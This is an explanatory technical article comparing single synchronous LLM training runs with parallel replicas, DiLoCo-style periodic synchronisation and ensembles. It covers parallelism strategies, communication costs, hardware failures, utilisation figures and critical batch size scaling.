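# Training many model instances in parallel compared with training one large model in a single run

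## One training run or many: what is being compared

A large language model is a program whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights, and for the largest models it occupies thousands of specialised chips, mostly GPUs or Google's TPUs, for weeks or months. A developer with a fixed number of chips can have them all work in step on one set of weights, which is a single synchronous run. Or the developer can divide the chips into groups, have each group train its own copy of the model, and combine the copies periodically, once at the end, or never. The choice affects both how much arithmetic the chips do in a month and how much the model learns from a given amount of arithmetic, and improving one often worsens the other.

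### What happens in a training step

*The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an open guide to training on GPU clusters, describes training as three repeated operations. In the forward pass, the model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss measures how far off those predictions were. In the backward pass, the chips compute the gradient, which shows how a slight change in each weight would change the loss. Then the optimiser, a rule for turning gradients into weight changes, updates all the weights. Adam, a common optimiser, also keeps two running averages per weight, so each update depends partly on earlier gradients. One round of these three operations is called a training step.

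Recent models typically use batches of 4 to 60 million tokens, according to the *Playbook*. Even with batches this large, a long run takes many steps. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the number for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, at about 235,000. Extra chips can shorten a step or enlarge its batch, but the steps must still run one after another, because each starts from the weights that the previous one produced.

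Researchers measure the cost of training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. For a model of N parameters (another word for weights) and D tokens of text, the total C is close to

C ≈ 6ND

The estimate of 6N FLOP per token appears in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. *CWM* (2025) explains that the backward pass takes about twice as much compute, because it calculates gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs of each layer, which adds about 4 FLOP per weight.

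The rule leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the others in the text. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates that the omitted compute exceeds the compute the rule counts once the text is longer than about eight times the width of the model, or roughly 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000.

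The larger version of Apertus, an open language model from Switzerland, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In *Apertus* (2025), the developers give a more detailed estimate of 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 7% higher. The main run used around 6 million GPU-hours, and they estimate that a repeat would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs.

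The rule holds however the training is arranged. Eight copies of a model use the same total compute as one copy that reads all the text if each reads an eighth of it, and eight times as much if each reads all of it.

### The single run already contains many copies

According to the *Playbook*, a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1,120 gigabytes for its weights, gradients and optimiser averages. An H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, holds 80 gigabytes, so one copy of the model has to be split across at least 14 of them even before it processes any data. A cluster of several thousand chips can hold many copies, and developers use it to run many at once. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how the Apertus team split each copy across chips and ran many copies in parallel on different data.

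The second half of that recipe is data parallelism. Suppose the cluster holds R full copies, or replicas. Each replica takes 1/R of the batch and computes a gradient from its share. An all-reduce, a network operation that sums a quantity over all chips and hands every chip the result, then turns the R gradients into their average:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_R) / R

When each replica processes an equal share of the batch, the average of their gradients is the gradient of the whole batch. Every replica starts the step with the same weights and applies the same update, so the copies stay identical, which is why people speak of one model. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one enormous chip had processed the whole batch.

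Both approaches train the same number of model replicas on a given cluster, but they differ in how often and how fully the replicas combine what they have learned. "One large model or many instances" is therefore a slightly misleading way to put the choice. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, makes the relation explicit. If a cluster has room for R replicas in a single synchronous ("monolithic") run, dividing it into M independent "learners" leaves each learner with R/M replicas.

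### From every step to never

The synchronisation interval, H, is the number of steps a replica takes alone before its weights are combined with the others'. In the single synchronous run, H is 1 and the replicas exchange gradients.

With H in the tens or hundreds, the replicas drift apart because each trains on different text. At the end of each interval, every replica sends out the total change in its weights. An outer step averages these changes, uses the average to update the shared weights, and sends the new weights back to every replica. DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, is the best-known method of this kind, though the idea of training copies separately and averaging them dates back at least to 1993. According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo's developers found that exchanging only every 500 steps reduced performance only slightly. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter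 model that contributors trained over the internet, exchanged every 100 steps. At that rate, DeepSeek v3's 235,000 training steps would need about 2,350 exchanges.

Training replicas that communicate infrequently is attractive because it reduces network traffic. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated training a 10-billion-parameter model with replicas in separate data centres. The synchronous run needed a connection of 104.8 gigabits per second to spend half its time computing, while a run with 300 steps between exchanges needed only 0.5 gigabits per second.

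If H equals the length of the whole run, the replicas are combined only once, after training ends. The developer can merge them by combining their weights into one model, or keep them separate and average their predictions each time someone uses them. The second approach, called an ensemble, multiplies the compute needed for each answer by the number of models.

Copies can combine more or less completely, regardless of how often they do so. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), the copies mix without forming an exact global average, which leaves some disagreement between them but reduces waiting. Decoupled DiLoCo splits the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one per step, so each weight is exchanged once every 24 steps. Its central synchroniser can also proceed when only some of the copies have reported.

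### Instances that gather experience

Reinforcement learning adds arrangements that do not fit on this scale. In this kind of training, the model learns from its own scored attempts at tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem. Developers commonly split the work between actors and a trainer. The actors run copies of the model and record their attempts, called rollouts. The trainer collects the rollouts, computes gradients and updates the weights, then sends the new weights to the actors.

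Most of the instances in such a system compute no gradients. INTELLECT-2 trained a single 32-billion-parameter model on rollouts from more than 800 nodes, and generating the rollouts took four times as much compute as training on them. It was the largest run of this kind over the internet that Epoch AI had found by the end of 2025. The actors do not have to wait for the newest weights. In asynchronous systems they often use weights that are two to five steps old, and this lag is called the staleness of their experience.

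A population of agents is a still looser arrangement. Each agent has and updates its own weights, and the agents may train with different settings, on different tasks, or against each other. They may share experience, copy the weights or settings of a more successful agent, or share nothing. Training may produce a whole group of different agents, whereas every other arrangement in the table below, except the ensemble, produces one model.

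| Arrangement | What each instance holds | What passes between instances | How often | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single synchronous run | An identical copy of the weights | Gradients | Every step | One model |
| Replicas with periodic synchronisation | A copy that drifts between exchanges | Accumulated weight changes | Every H steps, from tens to hundreds | One model |
| Replicas that never wait | A copy at its own stage of progress | Weights, often in fragments, through a synchroniser | Continually, with whichever replicas are ready | One model |
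| Separate training, then merging | Its own weights | Final weights | Once, at the end | One model |
| Ensemble | Its own weights | Nothing during training; predictions in use | Never | Several models that answer jointly |
| Many actors, one trainer | Actors: a recent copy of the trainer's weights | Rollouts one way, new weights the other | Rollouts continually, weights every step or every few steps | One model |
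| Population of agents | Its own weights, often its own task or settings | Experience, settings, copied weights, or nothing | Occasionally or never | Several agents, or the best of them |

### Throughput and goodput

Throughput is the amount of training work done per unit of time, in tokens or FLOP per second. Throughput multiplied by training time equals total training compute, which EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* gives as 6ND. Apertus used 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 6 million GPU-hours, or about 310 trillion FLOP per second for each GPU, a little under a third of the chip's nominal peak of 989 trillion. Throughput rarely grows in proportion to the number of chips. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that training the successor model on 512 nodes instead of 256 kept roughly 90% of the efficiency, so doubling the hardware increased throughput by a factor of about 1.8.

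Large runs sometimes stop, so their efficiency depends on more than their speed while running. Goodput is the share of allotted hardware time spent on training steps that count. In *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), an account of Google's TPU fleet, work done since the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the run's state) doesn't count if the run crashes, because the chips have to do it again. Google's full measure multiplies three fractions: the share of time in which all the chips a job needs are available at once, the share of that time in which the job makes progress that it saves, and the job's speed relative to an ideal. The Decoupled DiLoCo team uses the word more narrowly, for the percentage of allocated cluster time spent on useful steps, and leaves out the speed of each step.

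### Learning per unit of compute

Two training arrangements can use the same number of FLOPs on the same text and end with different losses, though the differences look small. For a model with 2.4 billion parameters, Charles and colleagues measured a loss of 2.326 for the ordinary synchronous run and 2.351 for eight replicas that combined their updates every 30 steps, a gap of 1.1%.

A gap in loss is easier to interpret as a compute penalty, the factor by which a method must increase its compute to match the loss of a single synchronous run. In these experiments, the loss with eight replicas fell in proportion to N^−0.1018, where N is the number of parameters, so closing a 1.1% gap takes a model about 11% larger. The researchers trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, so a model 11% larger also trains on 11% more text, and closing even this small gap takes 1.11², or about 1.23, times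 the compute. The same calculation for their 90-million-parameter model gives a penalty of about 1.8, so the penalty shrank considerably as the models grew.

Epoch AI summarizes the same experiments as a single penalty of 1.5 for eight replicas and extends it "naively" to about 6 for 10,000. That extension deserves little weight, because the study tested no more than eight replicas and a single figure hides the dependence on model size. An earlier measurement is closer to the lower end. Four nodes that trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model and communicated every 125 steps needed 20% more compute, according to a forum discussion of *INTELLECT-1 Release*.

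### Winning on one and losing on the other

Decoupled DiLoCo reports a trade-off between goodput and model quality in training a 2-billion-parameter model with eight learners on two generations of TPU, where some learners were faster than others. When the synchroniser waited for all eight learners, goodput was 84% and the model averaged 54.4 on a set of text benchmarks. When it waited for only one, goodput rose to 100%, but the text average fell to 51.4. The score on vision benchmarks fell much further, from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding a brief grace period for late learners raised the text average to 55.3 and kept goodput at 100%, so careful design can sometimes avoid the trade-off.

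Where it cannot, the two quantities have to go into one sum. For n chips that each deliver f FLOP per second over an allotted time t, with goodput g and compute penalty p,

effective compute = n × f × t × g / p

Effective compute here means the compute a single uninterrupted synchronous run would need to reach the same loss. With equal chips and equal time, the comparison depends only on g/p.

The Decoupled DiLoCo paper simulates clusters in which each chip fails about once a year. With 1.2 million chips, goodput was 58% for a single run that can continue without its broken parts and 88% for eight learners. Dividing the eight learners' goodput by the penalty of 1.23 from the 2.4-billion-parameter experiment gives them an effective 72% of the cluster, compared with 58% for the single run. With the small model's penalty of 1.8, they get only 49%. Cluster size matters as much as the penalty.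 With 150,000 chips, the simulated goodputs were 88% and 98%, and a penalty of 1.23 reduces the eight learners to 80%, less than the single run. These calculations combine simulated failures with penalties from a different and much smaller set of experiments, so they illustrate the method but don't predict how a real cluster would perform. The break-even penalty, however, depends only on the simulated goodputs. Eight learners do better than the single run if their penalty is below about 1.5 (88/58) in the larger cluster, or 1.11 (98/88) in the smaller one.

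## How one synchronous run uses its chips, and what slows it

In a single synchronous run, every chip must finish its part of a step before the next step can begin, so a delay on one chip delays all of them. Large runs typically do less than half the arithmetic their chips could do in theory. Time is lost to moving data between chips, waiting for slow chips, and restarting after faults.

### One step on 16,384 GPUs

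*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on up to 16,384 H100s. In its largest ordinary configuration, the cluster held 128 copies of the model, each spread over 128 GPUs. Each training step covered about 16 million tokens, so each copy processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens.

The GPUs in each copy formed 16 groups of eight. The first group held the first layers of the network, the second held the next layers, and so on. In the forward pass, each group passed its results, called activations, to the next, and the last group computed the loss. The backward pass then ran through the groups in reverse, and each GPU added up the gradients for the weights it held.

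At that point the 128 copies had 128 different gradients, which an all-reduce had to combine. Meta used a variant called fully sharded data parallelism, which splits the all-reduce into two halves. In the first half, each GPU receives the finished sum for only one share of the gradient. The GPU updates the matching share of the weights, so it needs to store the optimiser's averages for only that share. In the second half, the GPUs send one another the updated weights, and the next step can start. At Meta's reported speed of 400 trillion FLOP per second per GPU, the 6ND rule implies that the whole step took about six seconds.

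### Four ways to divide the work

Data parallelism produced Llama 3's 128 copies. Tensor parallelism split each layer among the eight GPUs in a group, and pipeline parallelism spread the layers over the 16 groups. A fourth kind, expert parallelism, applies only to mixture-of-experts models. Each layer in these models contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to one or a few of them.

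*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how many numbers each kind of parallelism moves between chips in one step. In the table, N is the number of parameters, b the number of tokens in a batch, L the number of layers and d the width of the model. R, T, P and X are the number of ways that data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism, respectively, divide the work.

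| Kind | What each chip or group holds | When data has to move | Numbers moved per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A full copy of the model and a share of the batch | Once per step | 2N(R − 1) |
| Tensor | A slice of every weight matrix in its layers | After every one or two matrix multiplications | 4Lbd(T − 1) |
| Pipeline | A run of consecutive layers | At each boundary between groups | 2bd(P − 1) |
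| Expert | Some of the experts in each layer | On the way to the experts and back, in every such layer | 2bd(L − 1)(X − 1)/X |

The formula for tensor parallelism covers the usual case, in which developers slice each matrix along one dimension. The formula for expert parallelism applies when the model sends each token to only one expert per layer. Sending each token to several experts increases the traffic.

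These amounts differ widely for Falcon-180B, an open model from 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives its layout as 64 copies, each split into eight pipeline stages and eight tensor slices. With Falcon's 80 layers, width of 14,848 and batch of about 4.2 million tokens, the formulas imply that tensor parallelism moves about six times as many numbers as the gradient exchange, while pipeline parallelism moves about 4% as many as the gradient exchange.

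How much communication slows a run depends on its timing as well as its volume. The gradient exchange happens once per step, and chips can do much of it while they compute. The other three kinds of communication interrupt the calculation, because the next layer cannot start until the previous layer's results arrive. Tensor parallelism therefore needs links with high capacity and very little delay. Expert parallelism needs much the same, since tokens may have to reach any chip that holds an expert. Pipeline parallelism needs little capacity, but late activations leave the next group of chips idle.

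Links are fastest over short distances. *Breaking Routing And Inter-device Dependencies in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists the speeds for a server with four H100s. Each GPU can send 450 gigabytes per second to the other three, but the server's four network adapters can each send only 50 gigabytes per second to other servers, one ninth as much. Meta therefore kept tensor parallelism inside servers of eight GPUs, ran pipeline parallelism over the network between servers, and ran data parallelism over the longest routes.

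Distance can slow communication even between fast machines. On Frontier, an American supercomputer, *X-MoE* (2025) timed the exchange that expert parallelism relies on, in which every chip sends data to every other. The delay stayed fairly stable from 32 to 256 GPUs and rose sharply beyond that. A rack on Frontier holds up to 256 GPUs, and the researchers suspected that traffic between racks was competing with other users' jobs. They limited expert parallelism to 256 GPUs.

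Pipeline parallelism also wastes time in a way that faster links cannot fix. At the start of a step, the last group has nothing to do until the first data has passed through all the others, and near the end the early groups run out of work. Engineers call this idle time the pipeline bubble. To shrink it, they cut the batch into m microbatches that follow one another through the groups, which leaves each group idle for a fraction

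(P − 1) / (P − 1 + m)

of the step. With Llama 3's 16 groups and 16 sequences per copy, the simplest schedule would leave the GPUs idle for 15/31, or 48%, of the time. Meta therefore used an interleaved schedule, in which each group holds several separate slices of the network and each microbatch passes through the group several times. If every group held eight slices, the idle share would fall to 15/143, or about 10%. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also describe a schedule that removes the bubble entirely by postponing part of the backward pass to moments when a GPU would otherwise be idle. It needs about twice the memory and at least 2P − 1 microbatches.

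All these schedules work better with more microbatches per copy, so adding copies without enlarging the batch makes the bubble larger. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs with the same 16-million-token batch, its utilisation fell from 43% to 41%, which the company attributed to each copy's smaller share of the batch.

### What the gradient exchange costs

Each copy of a model with 70 billion parameters has 140 gigabytes of gradients to share if they are stored as 16-bit numbers, two bytes each. If eight copies each sent all their gradients to the other seven, every copy would send 980 gigabytes. With a ring all-reduce, each copy sends a quarter of that to get the same result.

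The copies form a ring, and each cuts its gradient into eight pieces of 17.5 gigabytes. In each round, every copy sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers to it and passes on the result in the next round. After seven rounds, each copy holds one piece that contains the sum over all eight. Seven more rounds carry the finished pieces around the ring. Each copy has then sent 14 pieces:

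2 × 7/8 × 140 = 245 gigabytes

For R copies the factor is 2(R − 1)/R, which approaches 2 as R grows, so each of a thousand copies would send 280 gigabytes, not much more than each of eight would. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that any all-reduce built from partial sums must send at least this much, unless the network equipment does some of the adding, which can halve the amount.

A link of 400 gigabits per second carries 50 gigabytes per second, so sending 245 gigabytes over one such link takes about 5 seconds. At 1 gigabit per second, the speed of a good home connection, it takes about 33 minutes. Suppose each copy runs on 16 GPUs, each doing 400 trillion FLOP per second. The eight copies then need about 33 seconds to process a batch of 4 million tokens. If the chips could not compute during the transfer, using one fast link per copy would make the step 15% longer, while using the slow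 connection would leave the chips idle more than 98% of the time.

Real clusters transfer the gradient much faster than one link per copy would allow, because each GPU usually has its own network connection and sends only its slice of the gradient. With 16 links per copy, the transfer takes about 0.3 seconds. The newest equipment has far more capacity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* counts 72 connections of 400 gigabits per second on an Nvidia NVL72 rack, or 28.8 terabits per second in total, which would carry 245 gigabytes in about 0.07 seconds.

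Developers also have the chips transfer data while they calculate. The backward pass starts at the last layer, so the chips can send that layer's gradients while they compute those of earlier layers. Meta did this and also fetched weights before the GPUs needed them. Even so, GPUs cannot always send data at full speed. Meta's network joined 3,072 GPUs into a pod with full capacity between any two of them, but the connections between pods could carry only a seventh of what the GPUs could send. Meta therefore arranged its jobs to limit traffic between pods.

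The exchange becomes harder to overlap with computation as the cluster grows. If the 70-billion-parameter model runs as 128 copies on 2,048 GPUs with the same 4-million-token batch, the computation takes 2 seconds instead of 33. The exchange takes slightly longer than before, about 0.35 seconds over 16 links, and now equals 17% of the computation time. A larger batch would lower that percentage, but beyond the critical batch size, adding data to each step saves few steps.

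### Waiting for the slowest chip

Chips also wait when one of them, called a straggler, takes longer than the rest to finish its share of the work. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined 3,079 pretraining jobs that ByteDance ran between January and May 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. They used records of when each operation started and ended to estimate how long each job would have taken if comparable operations had all taken the same time.

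Stragglers slowed 42.5% of the jobs by at least 10%, and the worst jobs wasted 45% of their resources. The cause was often uneven work and seldom a faulty machine. Some pipeline groups had more to do than others, and some microbatches contained longer texts, which need more attention compute than shorter texts adding up to the same number of tokens. Pauses while the software cleared unused memory also caused many delays. Most steps of an affected job were slow by a similar amount, and larger jobs were not slowed more than smaller ones.

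The last finding suggests that engineers can remove much of the waiting in large synchronous runs by dividing the work better. For Llama 3, Meta gave the first and last pipeline groups one layer fewer each, because the last group also had to compute the output and the loss. But only 3.6% of the ByteDance jobs used 5,000 GPUs or more, and ByteDance had built its network with spare capacity to avoid congestion. On less orderly clusters, the machines cause more of the slowdown. *TrainMover* (2024) cites measurements in which competing programs and network trouble slowed training by about 35% on average.

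### How much of the hardware real runs use

Engineers measure the combined effect of these delays as model FLOP utilisation, or MFU. MFU is the arithmetic the model requires, usually counted with the 6ND rule, divided by the arithmetic the chips could do in the same time at their nominal peak.

| Run | Chips | MFU | Trillion FLOP per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | H100 | 38–43% | 380–430 |
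| Apertus 70B (2025) | GH200 | about 31% | about 310 |
| Beam (2026) | B300 | 21% (18% including warm-up after restarts) | about 470 (405) |
| EUROPA trial (2026) | GH200 | about 26% | about 256 |

The figures for Beam come from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) reports about 1,300 tokens per second per GPU for the EUROPA trial, and the 6N rule converts that to FLOP. The trial's 384 GPUs held a single copy of the model, so it gives little evidence of how much exchanging gradients among many copies slows a run.

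The newer percentages are lower, but a B300 at 21% of its peak still does more arithmetic than an H100 at 43%. The type of model also affects the percentage. EUROPA's model has 952 billion parameters but uses only 32.8 billion for each token, so the chips store and move a lot of data for relatively little arithmetic. Software makes a large difference too. EUROPA started at 90 tokens per second per GPU and reached 1,300 on the same machines, partly by removing most of the optimiser's communication.

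A cluster can grow without losing much efficiency. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) trained a 220-billion-parameter model on between 384 and 12,288 GPU tiles, the units into which Intel divides its GPUs. At the largest size they kept around 90% of the efficiency they had at the smallest, so 32 times the hardware gave about 29 times the throughput.

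Utilisation can change which of two models is the better choice. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) divides a model's required FLOP by MFU and goodput to get the hardware compute the run uses. In trials on 64 GPUs, one configuration had a lower loss than another at equal model FLOP for much of the run. At equal hardware compute, the second configuration had the lower loss over the longer run because it kept the chips busier.

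### When chips fail

A synchronous run usually stops when any of its chips fails. If failures are independent, the average time between them across the cluster is

time between failures of the cluster = time between failures of one chip / number of chips

During 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta counted 466 interruptions. It had planned 47 of them, for purposes such as maintenance, and the other 419 were unexpected. That is one unexpected stop about every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. With 16,384 GPUs, the formula gives

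16,384 × 54 / 419 ≈ 2,110 days,

or about 5.8 years per GPU. The true figure is somewhat lower if part of the period used fewer GPUs. It includes software bugs and network faults, so it describes a GPU together with everything it depends on. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* works with almost the same number, one failure per 50,000 hours.

Reliability varies a lot between clusters, however. *TrainMover* also cites a figure from Meta of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs, or only 0.9 years per GPU. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* assumes one year per chip in its simulations, which is close to that figure. At Llama 3's failure rate, a cluster would need about 7 million GPUs to fail as often as the simulated cluster of 1.2 million chips. Eight independent learners may therefore need a much larger cluster than the simulation suggests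 to gain the same advantage.

The time lost to a failure depends on how quickly the run recovers. Meta reported that its run spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. Spread over 466 interruptions, the remaining time comes to at most 17 minutes each, including lost work and restarting. On 100,000 equally reliable GPUs, a failure would occur about every 30 minutes, and losing 17 minutes each time would waste more than half of the run. A larger run therefore has to recover much faster. Epoch AI argues that keeping checkpoints in GPU memory, instead of on slower storage, would allow training on more than a million GPUs. Google's elastic runs also reduce the loss by continuing on the remaining hardware while a broken part is out of service.

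### Where moving data sets a limit

Even a cluster that never failed would eventually have trouble using more chips on one model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph studied this limit with a program that, for a given amount of training compute, tries the possible combinations of the four kinds of parallelism and finds the smallest cluster that can finish in three months. They assume 20 training tokens per parameter, no failures, an even spread of tokens over the experts, and a usable batch size that grows only with the sixth root of training compute.

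Under these assumptions, a larger run needs more chips, but the batch and the width of the model grow too slowly to give every chip a large piece of work. Small pieces are inefficient. Multiplying two d × d matrices takes about 2d³ FLOP and moves about 3d² numbers to or from memory, so halving d cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight but the memory traffic by a factor of only four. Once the pieces are small enough, the chips spend more time moving numbers than multiplying them.

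Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set the threshold at the point where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For H100s, they find a threshold of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for ordinary models, which use every weight for every token, and 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for mixture-of-experts models. The older A100 has a slightly higher threshold for ordinary models, 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because Nvidia increased the H100's arithmetic speed more than its memory and link speeds.

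Past the threshold, a developer can still train larger models by accepting lower utilisation, until delay sets an absolute limit. Training a model of N parameters on 20N tokens takes 20N/B steps with a batch of B tokens. Each step passes through the layers one after another, with two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction. If each multiplication takes at least a time t because of unavoidable delays, the run can finish only if

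N ≤ (training time × B) / (80 × number of layers × t)

Epoch AI assumes a three-month run, a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds. Each step then takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so the largest model that can be trained in that time has about 400 trillion parameters and requires 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Adding chips would not raise this limit, because the delays alone take up the full three months.

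Funding would probably run out before that. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices. By the same arithmetic, reaching the lower threshold of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would cost more than 20 billion dollars. In their model, a tenfold reduction in delays would raise the lower threshold to 10²⁹ FLOP, and connecting every GPU at the speed now available inside a server would raise it to 4 × 10²⁹. Both changes together would raise it to 5 × 10³¹.

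The estimates are uncertain because the limit grows with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, so tripling the batch size raises it about ninefold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their simple formulas could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude. A study published days before theirs found that the usable batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training text. When Epoch AI put this into the model, the point at which utilisation drops moved from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

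Epoch AI's later analysis of decentralised training considers a hypothetical synchronous run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is beyond the original threshold and about a hundred times the size of Grok 4, which Epoch AI then considered the largest run so far. The run would take about 100 days with a batch of 1.1 billion tokens. Each step would last almost five seconds, long enough for an all-reduce between distant data centres to add no more than 5% to the training time. Epoch AI assumes rather than derives 30% utilisation inside each data centre, so the example shows that the exchange between sites can be fast enough, but not how well the chips within a site would work together. The long steps also depend on the very large batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller experiments. With DeepSeek v3's largest batch of 63 million tokens, each step would have to finish in less than 0.3 seconds,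 and the all-reduce alone would take most of that.

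## How many replicas can help: the critical batch size

Adding replicas to a single synchronous run usually enlarges its batch, because each replica needs at least one sequence per step and its chips work less efficiently when it gets less text. More replicas therefore help only if the model learns more per step from a larger batch. It does up to a point, but well beyond the critical batch size, extra replicas increase the total compute used and barely shorten the run.

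### Noise in the gradient

Training aims to follow the gradient averaged over all the text the model might see. A batch is a sample of that text, so its gradient differs from that average by random noise. Averaging over B examples divides the variance of the noise by B. When the noise is much larger than the gradient, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress a step can make, because the optimiser can safely take a longer step. When the noise is small, two random batches give almost the same gradient, so computing both is mostly wasted work.

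McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, measured the balance with a quantity they called the gradient noise scale. In its simplest form it is

B_noise = tr(Σ) / |G|²

Here |G|² is the squared length of the true gradient, and tr(Σ) is the variance of the gradient across examples, summed over all the weights. When the batch size equals the noise scale, the noise in the batch's gradient estimate is as large as the true gradient.

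To see what this means for progress, they approximated the loss near the current weights by a quadratic curve and calculated the step length that lowers the expected loss most. The improvement from that step is

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise / B)

where ΔL_max is the improvement a noiseless gradient would allow. A batch one tenth the size of the noise scale achieves 9% of the maximum. A batch equal to the noise scale achieves 50%, and one four times as large achieves 80%.

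The simple form of the noise scale assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction. An exact version weights the noise by the curvature, but this takes a lot of computation for a large model. The simple version needs almost no extra computation in a synchronous run, because the replicas' separate gradients and their average already provide measurements at two batch sizes. The squared length of a gradient measured at batch size B is on average |G|² + tr(Σ)/B, so the two measurements are enough to solve for |G|² and tr(Σ).

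### Trading steps for data

Over a whole run, the same reasoning produces a trade-off between the number of steps and the amount of data needed to reach a given loss:

steps = S_min (1 + B_crit / B)

data = E_min (1 + B / B_crit)

A run approaches S_min, the smallest possible number of steps, when the batch is very large, and E_min, the smallest possible amount of data, when the batch is very small. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min / S_min.

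Suppose a model needs at least 10,000 steps and at least 40 billion tokens to reach some loss, which makes the critical batch size 4 million tokens. With a batch of 4 million, it needs 20,000 steps and 80 billion tokens, twice the minimum of each. With a batch of 16 million, it needs 12,500 steps and 200 billion tokens, or 1.25 times the minimum steps and five times the minimum data. Quadrupling the number of replicas cuts the steps by 37.5% and multiplies the compute by 2.5.

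| Batch size | Steps, relative to S_min | Data and compute, relative to E_min |
|---|---|---|
| B_crit / 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| B_crit | 2 | 2 |
| 4 × B_crit | 1.25 | 5 |
| 10 × B_crit | 1.1 | 11 |

The curve has no sharp corner, so the choice of critical batch size is partly a matter of convention. Some researchers put it at the first row of the table, where the extra data is only 20%.

McCandlish and colleagues tested the model on eight tasks, tuning the learning rate separately for each batch size. The critical size ranged from 20 images, for a small network that compresses and reconstructs them, to over 10 million observations, for agents playing the team game Dota 2. They couldn't run the full comparison for Dota, so that figure is a lower bound based on the batch the Dota team used. The noise scale generally predicted the critical size to within an order of magnitude. The critical size also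 typically grew at least tenfold during training, because the gradient shrinks as the model improves while the noise stays roughly constant.

Their only language model was a small recurrent network, a design that transformers have since replaced, so the later measurements matter more for the models developers train now.

### More data or a larger model?

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, an early study, fitted the critical batch size of language models as a function of loss alone, rising as the loss falls. If that were right, a larger model trained on the same text could use more replicas, because it would reach a lower loss.

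In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) tested this by varying model size and data separately. They trained transformers with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text and counted the steps each needed to reach a target loss at batch sizes from 64 to 16,384 sequences of 512 tokens. They held the learning rate constant and evaluated a running average of the weights, which let them continue each run until it reached the target. They defined the critical batch size by the 20% convention.

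When model size and training data increased together, the critical batch size rose from about 0.4 million tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest. Almost all of the increase came from the data. With the data fixed at 3.07 billion tokens, the critical batch size grew only as N^0.087, where N is the number of parameters, so a model eight times as large could use a batch about 20% larger. With the model fixed at 302 million parameters, it grew as D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens, which is close to a square root.

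They also gave a theoretical reason why model size matters so little. Beyond a certain width, suitably initialised networks follow nearly the same path when they train on the same data in the same order, so they should also respond to batch size in nearly the same way.

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, reached a similar result by a different route. They trained around 400 models, with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, and lowered the learning rate to zero over each run, as developers usually do. This makes it hard to stop exactly at a target loss. For each batch size, they therefore trained on several amounts of text, fitted a curve of loss against data, and read off how much data the target would need. Fitting the trade-off above to these points gave, with both quantities in tokens,

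B_crit ≈ 96 × D^0.462

where D is the minimum data needed to reach the loss. This is the batch size that doubles the data requirement, so the 20% threshold lies at a fifth of it.

The two studies also agree closely on the value of B_crit, at least for larger runs. The curve that Zhang and colleagues fitted for their 1.2-billion-parameter model implies a B_crit of 5.7 million tokens, and the formula from Bergsma and colleagues gives 5.8 million for the same amount of text. For the 85-million-parameter model, the figures differ more, at 1.1 and 1.6 million. The studies used different text, sequence lengths and learning-rate schedules, so their agreement makes the dependence of B_crit on the amount of data look fairly solid. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) supports this with a third approach, a scaling law that includes batch size directly. In that law, too, the effect of batch size on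 the number of steps changes with the amount of data and hardly at all with model size.

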